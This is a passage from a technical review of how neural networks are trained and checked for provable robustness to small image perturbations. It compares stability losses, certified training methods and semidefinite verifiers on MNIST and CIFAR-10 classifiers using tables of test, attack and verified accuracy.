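Xiao and colleagues suggest that such heavy restrictions reduce accuracy so little on MNIST because most networks have many more parameters than the task requires. They think their methods compress a network into a simpler form, much as model compression does. If so, a larger network should lose less accuracy, and it did at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. The stability loss lowered test accuracy by 0.26 points in the smaller network and 0.09 points in the larger one.

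CIFAR-10 fits this account less well. A network with no unstable ReLUs is linear over the allowed changes to one image. That may be enough to tell digits apart, but photographs may need more nonlinearity. Xiao and colleagues say that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

They also gave the stability loss more weight on CIFAR-10, which complicates the comparison. At 8/255 the weight was 0.002, about 17 times the MNIST value at ε = 0.1, and the number of unstable ReLUs fell from 666 to 54. A variant that used a cruder form of interval arithmetic left 278 unstable. Its test accuracy was 46.19%, almost six points higher than the main stabilised network's, and its verified accuracy was 18.90%, only 1.4 points lower. So stabilising the last few hundred units lowered test accuracy substantially and raised verified accuracy only slightly.

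### Neuron behaviour consistency

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pursues the same goal without computing bounds. It calls a unit consistent if its input has the same sign on an image and on a slightly altered copy. During training, a search like PGD looks for the altered copy on which the units behave most differently, and the loss penalises the difference. Signs provide no useful gradient for training, so the method compares the lists of unit inputs layer by layer with cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists are proportional. The loss also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. Unlike interval arithmetic, the search can miss some unstable units.

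Liu and colleagues compared PGD adversarial training, TRADES (a variant that penalises changes in the prediction), Xiao and colleagues' stability loss, and their own method, neuron consistency. They trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.3 and checked 1,000 images with α,β-CROWN, with 120 seconds per image. On their largest MNIST network, at ε = 0.2, accuracy under attack was between 95.5% and 96.1% for all four methods. Verified accuracy was 46.3% for neuron consistency and at most 2.3% for the others. Test accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points.

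Xiao and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 80.68% at ε = 0.3. Liu and colleagues trained a network of similar design with the stability loss and, by their account, the original settings, but α,β-CROWN proved only 3.9% of images robust. Only 1.4% of the network's ReLUs were stable, though its test accuracy was higher, at 99.2% against 97.33%. The gap in verified accuracy may arise because the original network also went through ℓ1 regularisation and two kinds of pruning, while Liu and colleagues describe their baseline only in terms of the stability loss. Either way, the ease of verification in the 2018 results seems to depend on the whole training and pruning procedure.

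The drawback is again clearer on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, which has about 165,000 parameters and was trained for perturbations of size 8/255.

| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, 6/255 | Verified accuracy, 2/255 | Verified accuracy, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 62.8% | 35.5% | 49.0% | 2.5% |
| TRADES | 59.2% | 36.8% | 46.5% | 5.0% |
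| Stability loss | 56.0% | 38.5% | 48.5% | 9.0% |
| Neuron consistency | 51.8% | 33.0% | 42.0% | 17.0% |

The neuron-consistency network ranks first on verified accuracy at 6/255 and last in every other column. At 2/255 the verifier finished on nearly every image, so the comparison there is almost exact. The verifier proved 84 of 200 images robust for the neuron-consistency network. It averaged 7.7 seconds on the images it either proved robust or timed out on, so at most three can have reached the 180-second limit. The network is therefore robust on at most 87 of the 200 images, and each of the other three on at least 93. This makes it the least robust of the four on these images at 2/255. At 6/255 the verifier timed out much more often, and the network's higher verified accuracy could come from greater robustness or just from easier proofs.

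Neuron consistency gave the lowest test accuracy on all three CIFAR-10 networks. Its attack accuracy at 8/255 was also the lowest on the smallest network, but mid-range on the other two. Combining it with the stability loss on the largest network raised verified accuracy at 2/255 by 32.5 points, but lowered attack accuracy by 18.6 points and test accuracy by 13.4.

Liu and colleagues noticed that unequal test accuracy made these comparisons hard to interpret, so they ran another experiment in which they started from ordinarily trained networks and tuned each method until test accuracies were close. On the smallest network at 2/255, with test accuracy around 69%, neuron consistency reached 46.0% verified accuracy and the stability loss 44.5%, with attack accuracies of 56.4% and 56.7%. At 75.0% test accuracy the gap was much wider. Neuron consistency had 56.1% attack accuracy and 33.0% verified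 accuracy, while the stability loss had 26.4% and 1.5%. So at similar test accuracy, neuron consistency achieved higher verified accuracy with little or no loss of attack accuracy. Both methods still lowered test accuracy, which was 77.6% for the ordinarily trained network.

They also varied the strength of their penalty on this network. With no penalty, test accuracy was 76.0%, 4.8% of ReLUs were stable and the verifier proved no images robust. A weight of 3 gave 70.0% test accuracy, 60.9% stable ReLUs and 34% verified accuracy. A weight of 9 raised the stable share to 74.3% and shortened the proofs, but test accuracy fell to 66.0%. Verified accuracy barely changed, at 32%, which is one fewer image out of the 50 tested. Attack accuracy also changed little, from 53.2% to 52.5%.

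### Sparsifying a network after training

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, make a trained network's weights sparse. They go through the layers in order, using a linear program to find new weights and constants for each layer with the smallest possible sum of absolute values. For each image in a validation set, every ReLU must stay active or inactive as before, the layer's outputs may move only within a tolerance, and the predicted label must not change. The program does not directly limit the network's behavior on other inputs, so the new network could be more or less robust than the old one.

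The team ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on a small MNIST network with two layers of 50 units, before and after the change. For each of 200 test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they checked whether an allowed change to the image could produce that label. Each of these 1,800 cases had a 600-second limit.

| | Robust | Not robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 41 | 805 | 954 |
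| Sparse network | 1,237 | 275 | 288 |

The original network would be robust in only 995 cases even if all its undecided cases were robust, so the sparse network is robust in at least 242 more. In 269 cases the verifier found a counterexample for the original and proved the sparse version robust, and the reverse never happened. An exact result for the sparse network overstates the original's robustness by at least 13 percentage points on these cases. Such direct measurements of how a change made to ease verification affects robustness are rare. This test covers a single, very small network, and for larger ones the verifier timed out on more than 75% of cases.

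Test accuracy on MNIST stayed in the same range, but a loss of a point or two would be hard to detect with 200 test images. Loosening the tolerance on a network with nine layers of 200 units lowered accuracy from above 90% to 80%. On two medical tasks, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain signals and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for networks that detect irregular heartbeats. Baninajjar and colleagues mostly report verified robustness rather than attack accuracy, so the Marabou test is the best evidence on whether actual robustness changed.

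Sparsity alone did not make a seven-layer MNIST network easier to verify. Nine pruned versions, with the smallest 10% to 90% of weights removed from each layer, kept good accuracy but showed no improvement. Xiao and colleagues' pruning did help, but only after ℓ1 regularisation had already pushed many weights towards zero.

### Binarized networks

A more drastic change is to restrict weights and unit outputs to two values each, which turns verification into a logic problem. Jia and Rinard did this with the same layer designs as Xiao and colleagues and verified their networks hundreds to thousands of times faster. Verification never timed out on the full test sets, so every robust accuracy they report for these networks is exact.

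The binarized networks still had to be trained to make them easier to verify. A binarized unit in effect counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. Low thresholds make the logic problem easier, so Jia and Rinard penalised thresholds above 5. On the larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the strongest penalty cut the mean solving time on 40 images from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds. It also lowered test accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17% and raised attack accuracy from 15.32% to 24.69%. The penalty made the network more robust, since robust accuracy was 20.08% with it and could not have exceeded the attack accuracy of 15.32% without it.

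Attack accuracy alone would have misled Jia and Rinard about how much more robust one of their networks was than another. PGD needs slopes, and a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 has none, so both training and attack use a substitute slope. With the usual substitute, a network had 22.79% attack accuracy but only 11.13% robust accuracy. Jia and Rinard then adjusted the slope to make the attack as strong as possible, and the resulting network had 24.69% attack accuracy and 20.08% robust accuracy. The two networks differ by about two points in attack accuracy and about nine in robust accuracy.

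Binarizing also lowers accuracy compared with real-valued networks. For the smaller CIFAR-10 design at 2/255, Jia and Rinard report 46.58% test accuracy and 26.13% robust accuracy, while Xiao and colleagues' stabilised network had 61.12% and at least 45.93%. At 8/255, the larger binarized network had 22.55% robust accuracy, slightly above the real-valued network's 19.80% verified accuracy, but its test accuracy was lower, at 35.00% against 42.81%. Xiao and colleagues checked only the first 1,000 images, and verification timed out on 5.4% of them, so the real-valued network may still be the more robust one.

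### Recent penalties, and verifiers that leave the network alone

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) applies a stability penalty to surrogates, networks that stand in for another model inside a mixed-integer program. For an unstable unit, the penalty is the smaller of $|l|$ and $u$, which is how far the nearer bound would have to move to make the unit stable. A stable unit contributes nothing. A unit with bounds −3 and 3 contributes 3 and receives a full-strength gradient, whereas the tanh loss would give it almost none. The penalty's effect on prediction error matters more in a surrogate than its effect on attack accuracy, because a surrogate has to reproduce the outputs of the model it replaces.

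The verification competition has also included networks trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe the CORA benchmark from the 2024 competition. Its proposers trained a single design, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, in three ways on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Two of the three training methods aim to make the network both more robust and easier to verify.

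*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that techniques such as stability training and replacing ReLUs with linear units "do not verify the original neural network". It instead looks for stable units during the proof. After branch and bound has fixed some ReLUs as active or inactive, others often become stable within that part of the search, so the verifier no longer has to split them. *Clip-and-Verify* likewise reduces the number of unstable units by tightening the bounds on their inputs. Neither method changes any weights, so a finished proof applies to the original network.

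## What does certified training change in a network?

At every training step, certified training proves an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the image could cause, then adjusts the weights to lower that bound. The most widely used version, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the bound with interval arithmetic. By contrast, stability losses and sparse weights make a network easier to verify but leave the proof until after training.

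### The interval loss

Each unit's interval has a centre $m$ and a radius $r$. At the input, $m$ is the image and $r$ is ε for every pixel. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

$$m' = mW + b, \qquad r' = r\,|W|,$$

where $|W|$ is the table of absolute weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. After the last layer, each logit has a lowest and a highest value. The worst-case logits combine the lowest value for the correct label with the highest value for every wrong one. Often no single image produces this combination, so the loss computed from it is at least as high as the loss on any allowed image.

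If an image's correct label has a logit of 2.5 and the only other label has 1, the usual loss, $\ln(1 + e^{\text{wrong} - \text{right}})$, is 0.20. If the intervals around these logits are [2, 3] and [0.5, 1.5], the worst-case logits are 2 and 1.5, which give a loss of 0.47. Doubling the intervals' widths to [1.5, 3.5] and [0, 2] raises the worst-case loss to 0.97, although the network's output on the original image is the same. Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving the logits apart or by narrowing the intervals.

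The full loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary and the worst-case loss:

$$\kappa\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + (1-\kappa)\, L\big(\text{worst-case logits}, y\big).$$

In the original recipe, the training radius grows gradually from zero to ε, because training is unstable if it grows too fast. Over the same period κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, falls from 1 to 0. Later work mostly kept κ fixed, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that networks did better when the ordinary loss kept more weight for longer.

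Weighted sums of this kind date from the first years of the field. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second network alongside the classifier to supply the numbers that determine the bound. Any numbers gave a valid bound, so the second network only had to learn ones that made it tight.

### Why the loss favours networks with tight bounds

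An interval loss penalises a network both for real weaknesses and for the looseness of the interval arithmetic. Training can reduce the second penalty by finding weights that make the intervals nearly exact. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out which weights do this, starting with networks that have no ReLUs.

In a two-layer network, each pixel $j$ affects each output $i$ through every hidden unit $k$. The strength of one such path is the product of its two weights, $w_{jk}v_{ki}$. The true effect of the pixel is the sum of the path strengths, so positive and negative paths can cancel. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values at each layer and loses the cancellation:

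$$\Big|\sum_k w_{jk}v_{ki}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_k |w_{jk}v_{ki}|.$$

The tiny network with hidden units $z + 2$ and $2 - z$ is an extreme case. Its two paths have strengths 1 and −1, so the true effect is zero, but the intervals give an effect of 2.

The two sides are equal only if, for each pixel and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. If the network has $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, training under this restriction can freely set only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs of the combined weights, or 199 of 10,000 when $d = 100$.

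Mao and colleagues define a network's tightness as the ratio of the true output width to the interval width. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a value near 0 means they are useless. For ReLU networks, they calculate tightness for input changes too small to switch any ReLU on or off. On a small MNIST network, this approximation was within 2.2% of an exact calculation at a radius of 0.1.

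Networks with random weights have very low tightness. A two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units starts at about 0.056, and tightness at initialization falls exponentially with depth. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) raises it. A four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially with PGD ended with a tightness of 0.001 at 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255, while IBP training ended at 0.803 and 0.977. Test accuracy was lower with IBP than with PGD, at 63.0% compared with 81.2% at 2/255 and 42.2% compared with 69.3% at 8/255.

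Mao and colleagues used certified training on CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that interval arithmetic could prove robust. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions. Widening the layers kept raising the share, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to 16 times the standard width. The theory suggests that width helps because a narrow layer has to mix its inputs to compress them, which can widen the intervals even when the layer keeps all the information in an image.

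Turning units off also narrows the intervals, because a unit that is always inactive passes on no uncertainty. However, turning off many units leaves the network fewer to tell images apart.

### Tighter relaxations can train worse networks

In most experiments, interval training has produced networks with higher test accuracy and higher verified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations, despite its looser bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) traces this to two other properties of a relaxation: continuity, meaning that the bound doesn't jump when the weights change slightly, and sensitivity, which is high when small weight changes move the bound erratically. Training follows the slope of the loss, so it can get stuck when a relaxation is tight but discontinuous or highly sensitive. Changing a relaxation to improve its tightness, continuity or sensitivity often made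 one of the other two worse.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to make tight relaxations usable. The strongest methods are still based on intervals, though intervals don't win every comparison. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the output. In *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), it reached 22.14% verified accuracy on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, against 19.82% for IBP, but it was 2.7 points behind IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

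The properties of a certified network depend partly on which bounds are easy to train with. Training with a different, equally valid bound would have produced a different network.

### Mixing the attack with the bound

Newer methods no longer require a valid bound on the worst-case loss during training, because a verifier proves robustness afterwards. The training loss only has to approximate the worst-case loss well, so it can lie between the loss under attack, which underestimates the worst case, and the interval loss, which overestimates it.

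SABR first runs a PGD attack, then propagates a small box around the image it finds instead of the full box of radius ε. A ratio λ sets the size of the small box: λ = 1 gives IBP and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. MTL-IBP computes both losses and adds them:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

TAPS uses intervals for the network's first layers and an attack for the rest, so that their errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same with SABR's smaller box.

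The CTBENCH team trained all of these on one seven-layer convolutional network with more than ten million parameters and tuned each method. They ran a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows CIFAR-10 results. For these networks, attack accuracy also takes into account the counterexamples that the verifier found.

| Training | Test accuracy, 2/255 | Attack accuracy, 2/255 | Verified accuracy, 2/255 | Test accuracy, 8/255 | Attack accuracy, 8/255 | Verified accuracy, 8/255 |
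|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At radius 2/255, mixing recovers about 11 points of test accuracy and 8 of verified accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP gains almost six points of test accuracy, but all four methods have nearly the same verified accuracy. The team searched values of α, the weight on the interval loss, from 0.01 to 0.05 for small radii and from 0.4 to 0.6 for large ones.

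Kaulen and colleagues gave four methods equal tuning budgets on the same network design and compared the whole range of trade-offs between test and verified accuracy. At a perturbation size of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP still performed best. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP were the best choices when test accuracy mattered more, but the differences between methods were small.

The methods in the table were tuned on the same images used for their final scores, which is common practice. Every method did worse when tuned instead on a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the table's figures are probably too high for new images.

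The newest methods add a teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first give a network adversarial training. A student with the same design then learns from the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

AD-CERT trains a student network to give an attacked image the probabilities that a teacher network gives the original, using KL divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This gives the student a finite target margin. If the teacher gives two labels 90% and 10%, the student's ideal margin between them is $\ln 9$, about 2.2. The ordinary loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. AD-CERT reached 65.08% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255.

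### Inside the trained networks

Certified networks have very few unstable ReLUs. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues estimated the share by feeding 50 randomly altered copies of each image through a network and counting the units that switched between active and inactive. This gives a lower bound on the share, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the true share is between 0.97% and 1.26% for IBP and between 1.53% and 3.42% for MTL-IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an IBP network had about a third as many unstable units as one trained with EDAC, a strong recent form of adversarial training. The EDAC network had far fewer than an ordinarily trained one.

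The share of active units did not follow the expected order. An ordinary MNIST network activated 43% of its units on an average image. At ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left more units inactive than IBP did but had higher test and verified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more units active than at ε = 0.1, but IBP did not. EDAC behaved like TAPS and MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more units active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. Inactive units are therefore not a defect in themselves. The problem seems to be that interval training can't keep units active when the task needs them, and permanently inactive units are hard to revive.

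Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. The team took six MNIST networks, each trained with a different certified method for ε = 0.3, and counted how many of them the verifier could prove robust on each of the 10,000 test images. If failures were independent, the verifier should have failed to prove all six networks robust on almost no images, but this happened on 452. It proved all six robust on 9,180 images, compared with an expected 6,816. Some images may be hard for any network. Whatever the reason, agreement among six certified networks is much weaker evidence than six independent results.

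### Certified and adversarial training on the same network

Melis and colleagues report all three accuracies for each teacher and its student. Both are seven-layer networks of the same design. They attack the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Test accuracy, adversarial / certified | Attack accuracy, adversarial / certified | Verified accuracy, adversarial / certified |
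|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 99.25% | 98.97% / 98.55% | about 0 / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 98.85% | 93.83% / 94.64% | about 0 / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 79.21% | 72.41% / 68.39% | about 0 / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 53.69% | 41.99% / 36.69% | about 0 / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 40.06% | 33.16% / 31.14% | about 0 / 28.19% |

The "about 0" entries come from only ten images per network. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and proved none robust. Even if it could prove a quarter of the test set robust, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. These entries show that the adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, but do not show that they are fragile.

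The MNIST results at ε = 0.3 do show that the certified network is more robust than the adversarially trained one. Its verified accuracy is above the other network's attack accuracy, so it is robust on at least 15 more of the 10,000 test images. That doesn't make certified training better in general. EDAC reached 95.02% attack accuracy at this radius in *CTBENCH*, so an EDAC network might be more robust than either.

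In the other four rows, which network is more robust depends on how many adversarial examples the attack missed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network is more robust if AutoAttack overstates its robust accuracy by less than 4.02 points, and less robust if AutoAttack overstates it by more than 7.33 points. At 8/255, the two thresholds are 5.30 and 6.15 points.

### Conclusions that depend on studying certified networks

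Someone who studied only certified networks would overestimate how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust. The seven-layer design reaches 91.27% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. At 2/255, certified training lowers this by 12 points and adversarial training by less than three. At 8/255, the drops are about 38 and 18 points. Greater robustness in the certified networks could account for some of the difference, but only if the attack overstates the adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy by more than the margins above.

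The same person would also trust attacks too much. For the certified networks in the last table, attack accuracy exceeds verified accuracy by 0.02 points on MNIST at 0.1 and by 0.85 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CTBENCH attributes these small gaps to the smoother loss of networks with few unstable units, which makes the worst image easier to find. Networks made verifiable in other ways can behave differently, as the stabilised MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues did at ε = 0.3, although their attack was plain PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

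Advice about network design would change too. Mao and colleagues found that widening the standard network raised verified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. They contrast this with earlier work on adversarial training, where wider networks had higher test accuracy but were less stable under small changes.

Robustness to other kinds of damage also depends on the training method. In *CTBENCH*, certified training helped more than adversarial training on MNIST digits reduced to their edges, and adversarial training helped more on digits with stripes. Both did worse than ordinary training when the brightness changed.

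### Does robustness itself require these changes?

Certified training may exaggerate a property that any robust network needs. The best evidence comes from networks trained without interval bounds. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured the interval loss of CIFAR-10 networks after adversarial training in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. The loss was lower when the training attack took more steps, and with five or ten PGD steps it also fell as the training radius grew. Strong attacks make a network behave more like a linear function near each image, which makes the intervals tighter. Adversarial training also reduces the number of unstable units.

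Interval bounds can also improve robustness to attacks. Adversarial training with a single-step attack takes little compute but can fail suddenly, when the network stays robust to that attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. De Palma and colleagues prevented this by adding a term based on interval bounds to the loss. On shallower CIFAR-10 networks at large radii, pure IBP training gave higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

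These results fit the idea that robustness requires some of the same structure as verifiability, but they don't show that it requires as much as IBP imposes. To test that, we need to train with weaker IBP regularization and see whether robust accuracy falls. Measuring verified accuracy alone isn't enough, because it also falls when robustness stays the same but becomes harder to prove.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network's robust accuracy is at most 56.10% and the MTL-IBP network's is at least 64.41%, so the network trained with less weight on the interval bounds is more robust by at least eight points. Mao and colleagues saw the same trend across certified methods at small radii, where networks with lower tightness had higher verified accuracy. Much of what pure IBP does to a network at 2/255 therefore makes it less robust.

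At 8/255 the evidence is inconclusive. The robust accuracy of the IBP network lies between 35.28% and 35.48%, and that of the MTL-IBP network between 35.41% and 36.02%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. Tightness is also high for both kinds of training at this radius, with values of 0.950 for SABR and 0.977 for IBP on the four-layer network. These figures fit the view that large radii require tight networks, but the cause could also be that every method in the comparison uses intervals.

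An adversarially trained network with very low tightness would be a better test at 8/255. If its robust accuracy were close to its attack accuracy, large radii would not require tight interval bounds. For the teacher in the table above, this would require showing that AutoAttack overstates the teacher's robust accuracy by less than 5.3 points, but the verifier made no progress on the ten images tested.

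Melis and colleagues had the same difficulty when they varied α on TinyImageNet from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Test accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the interval term got weaker. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply. Past that peak, the networks may be becoming both more robust and harder to verify, or the attack may be missing more adversarial examples.

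## What do verifiers find in networks that were not trained for them?

Most people train networks without verification in mind, and those who run a large training pipeline may be unable to change it to suit a verifier. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, call a network verification-agnostic if nobody adapted its training to the method that will later verify it. This includes networks from ordinary and adversarial training but not those from certified training, which fits the network to one kind of bound.

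The team tested proof methods on convolutional networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle without special training. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 units, and CNN-B has 2 million parameters and 20,000 units. In the network names, "Adv" means training on attacked images only, and "Mix" means equal weight on attacked and unaltered images. The attacks used to train the CIFAR-10 networks had a radius of 2.2/255, or 4.4/255 if the name ends in "-4". The team also tested several small, fully connected networks (MLPs) from earlier studies. They ran a PGD attack, a linear relaxation and a tighter semidefinite relaxation on 500 test images per network.

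| Network | Dataset and radius | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Verified, semidefinite | Verified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Nor (ordinary training) | MNIST, 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
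| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

For CNN-A on MNIST, the linear relaxation proved 2 of the 500 images robust and the semidefinite one proved 439. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at least 87.8%, but someone with only the linear result would have thought it had almost no robustness.

Only MLP-Nor had ordinary training, so the table is mostly evidence about adversarially trained networks. MLP-Nor's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 28.0% to 46.6%, at half the radius of the other MNIST test. Some of the adversarially trained networks were much easier to verify than others. Training with the larger radius made proofs at 2/255 easier but lowered test accuracy, while mixing unaltered images into the training data made proofs harder.

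The gap between attack accuracy and semidefinite verified accuracy grows with network size. It is 13.4 points for CNN-A-Mix and 31.2 for the larger CNN-B-Adv. In the pair trained with the larger radius, it is 7.8 points for the smaller network and 16.0 for the larger. The networks in each pair also differ in training, but the smaller one had the mixed training that makes proofs harder, so the comparison probably understates the effect of size. The gap grew further in the team's preliminary experiments on larger networks.

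### Why linear relaxations fail on these networks

A linear relaxation gives each unstable ReLU some slack, and the solver can use the slack in every unit at once, in whichever direction most reduces the correct label's margin. Adversarially trained networks have more total slack than networks trained for certification because they usually have many more unstable units.

A small example shows where the slack comes from. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and two units have inputs $v_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $v_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$. The largest possible value of $z_1 + z_2$ is 2, because the sum is $2x_1$ if both units are active and at most 2 if only one is.

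Each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2. The linear relaxation caps the output with the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at those two ends, which gives $z \le (v+2)/2$. Adding the two caps gives

$$z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The relaxation reaches 3 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. Both units then have an input of 1 and should output 1, but the relaxation lets each output 1.5.

The semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU that contains a product:

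$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z(z - v) = 0.$$

The last condition forces $z$ to be either 0 or $v$, and the first two make it the larger of the two. Limits on the inputs are also written as products, such as $x_1^2 \le 1$. Products make the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces each product of two quantities with a separate variable and arranges these variables in a square table. It then requires the table to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, calculated from the table, can't be negative. The square of a real number is never negative, so the relaxation excludes no actual input and its proofs are valid.

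The products connect the two units. In the example,

$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4,$$

so the two inputs can't both be large. A ReLU's output is $(v + |v|)/2$, which makes $z_1 + z_2$ equal to $x_1 + (|v_1| + |v_2|)/2$. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have absolute values that add up to at most $\sqrt 8$. The sum is therefore at most $1 + \sqrt 2$, or about 2.41, and this is the bound that the semidefinite relaxation gives. Its error is 0.41, compared with 1 for the linear relaxation.

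The table needs an entry for every pair of units. With a general-purpose solver, memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of units, reaching about 10 petabytes for 10,000 units. Dathathri and colleagues avoided writing the table out by using a solver that only needs to multiply it by a list of numbers, which takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. Every step also yields a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. A convolutional network could still take up to three hours per image on one GPU.

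### A ranking in exactly the wrong order

Dathathri and colleagues also tested three small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, whose training suited a verifier to different degrees. MLP-LP was trained to minimise a linear bound, MLP-SDP to minimise a semidefinite bound, and MLP-Adv with plain adversarial training.

| Network | Verified, linear | Verified, semidefinite | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
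| MLP-LP | 79.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| MLP-SDP | 39.5% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| MLP-Adv | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |

MLP-LP has the highest linear verified accuracy and MLP-Adv the lowest, but the true order of robustness on these 500 images is the reverse. MLP-Adv is robust on at least 91.0% of the images, MLP-SDP on between 85.2% and 86.4%, and MLP-LP on at most 81.2%.

The cause is the amount of robustness that the linear relaxation misses in each network. Write $R$ for robust accuracy, $V$ for verified accuracy and $G = R - V$ for the shortfall, which is never negative. For two networks,

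$$V_1 - V_2 = (R_1 - R_2) - (G_1 - G_2).$$

The linear relaxation puts MLP-LP's robust accuracy 52.8 points above MLP-Adv's, but it is actually 9.8 to 13.2 points lower. The ranking reverses because the relaxation underestimates MLP-Adv's robust accuracy by at least 64.4 points and MLP-LP's by at most 1.8.

MLP-Adv has three hidden layers and MLP-LP has one, so depth could account for part of MLP-Adv's shortfall. Depth can't explain the result for MLP-SDP, which, like MLP-LP, has a single hidden layer of 500 units. These two networks differ only in their training and weights, but the linear relaxation misses at least 45.7 points of robustness in MLP-SDP and at most 1.8 in MLP-LP. MLP-SDP leads MLP-LP by at least 4 points, or 20 images, so their order is less certain to hold on other test images than the order of MLP-Adv and MLP-LP.

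The share of images a semidefinite relaxation can prove robust also depends on the starting bounds for each unit's input. In 2018, an earlier team solved the semidefinite problem for these three networks and reported 80% of images proved robust for MLP-LP, 80% for MLP-SDP and 82% for MLP-Adv, which makes the networks look about equally robust. Dathathri and colleagues proved more, partly by starting from better bounds. For MLP-Adv, they proved 83.0% of images robust with bounds from interval arithmetic and 91.2% in a separate run with bounds from CROWN.

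A complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves some robust images unproven. On another adversarially trained MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, the semidefinite solver proved 79.2% of images robust, while an earlier study had reported 34.4% for a mixed-integer verifier.

### How much of the gap have newer verifiers closed?

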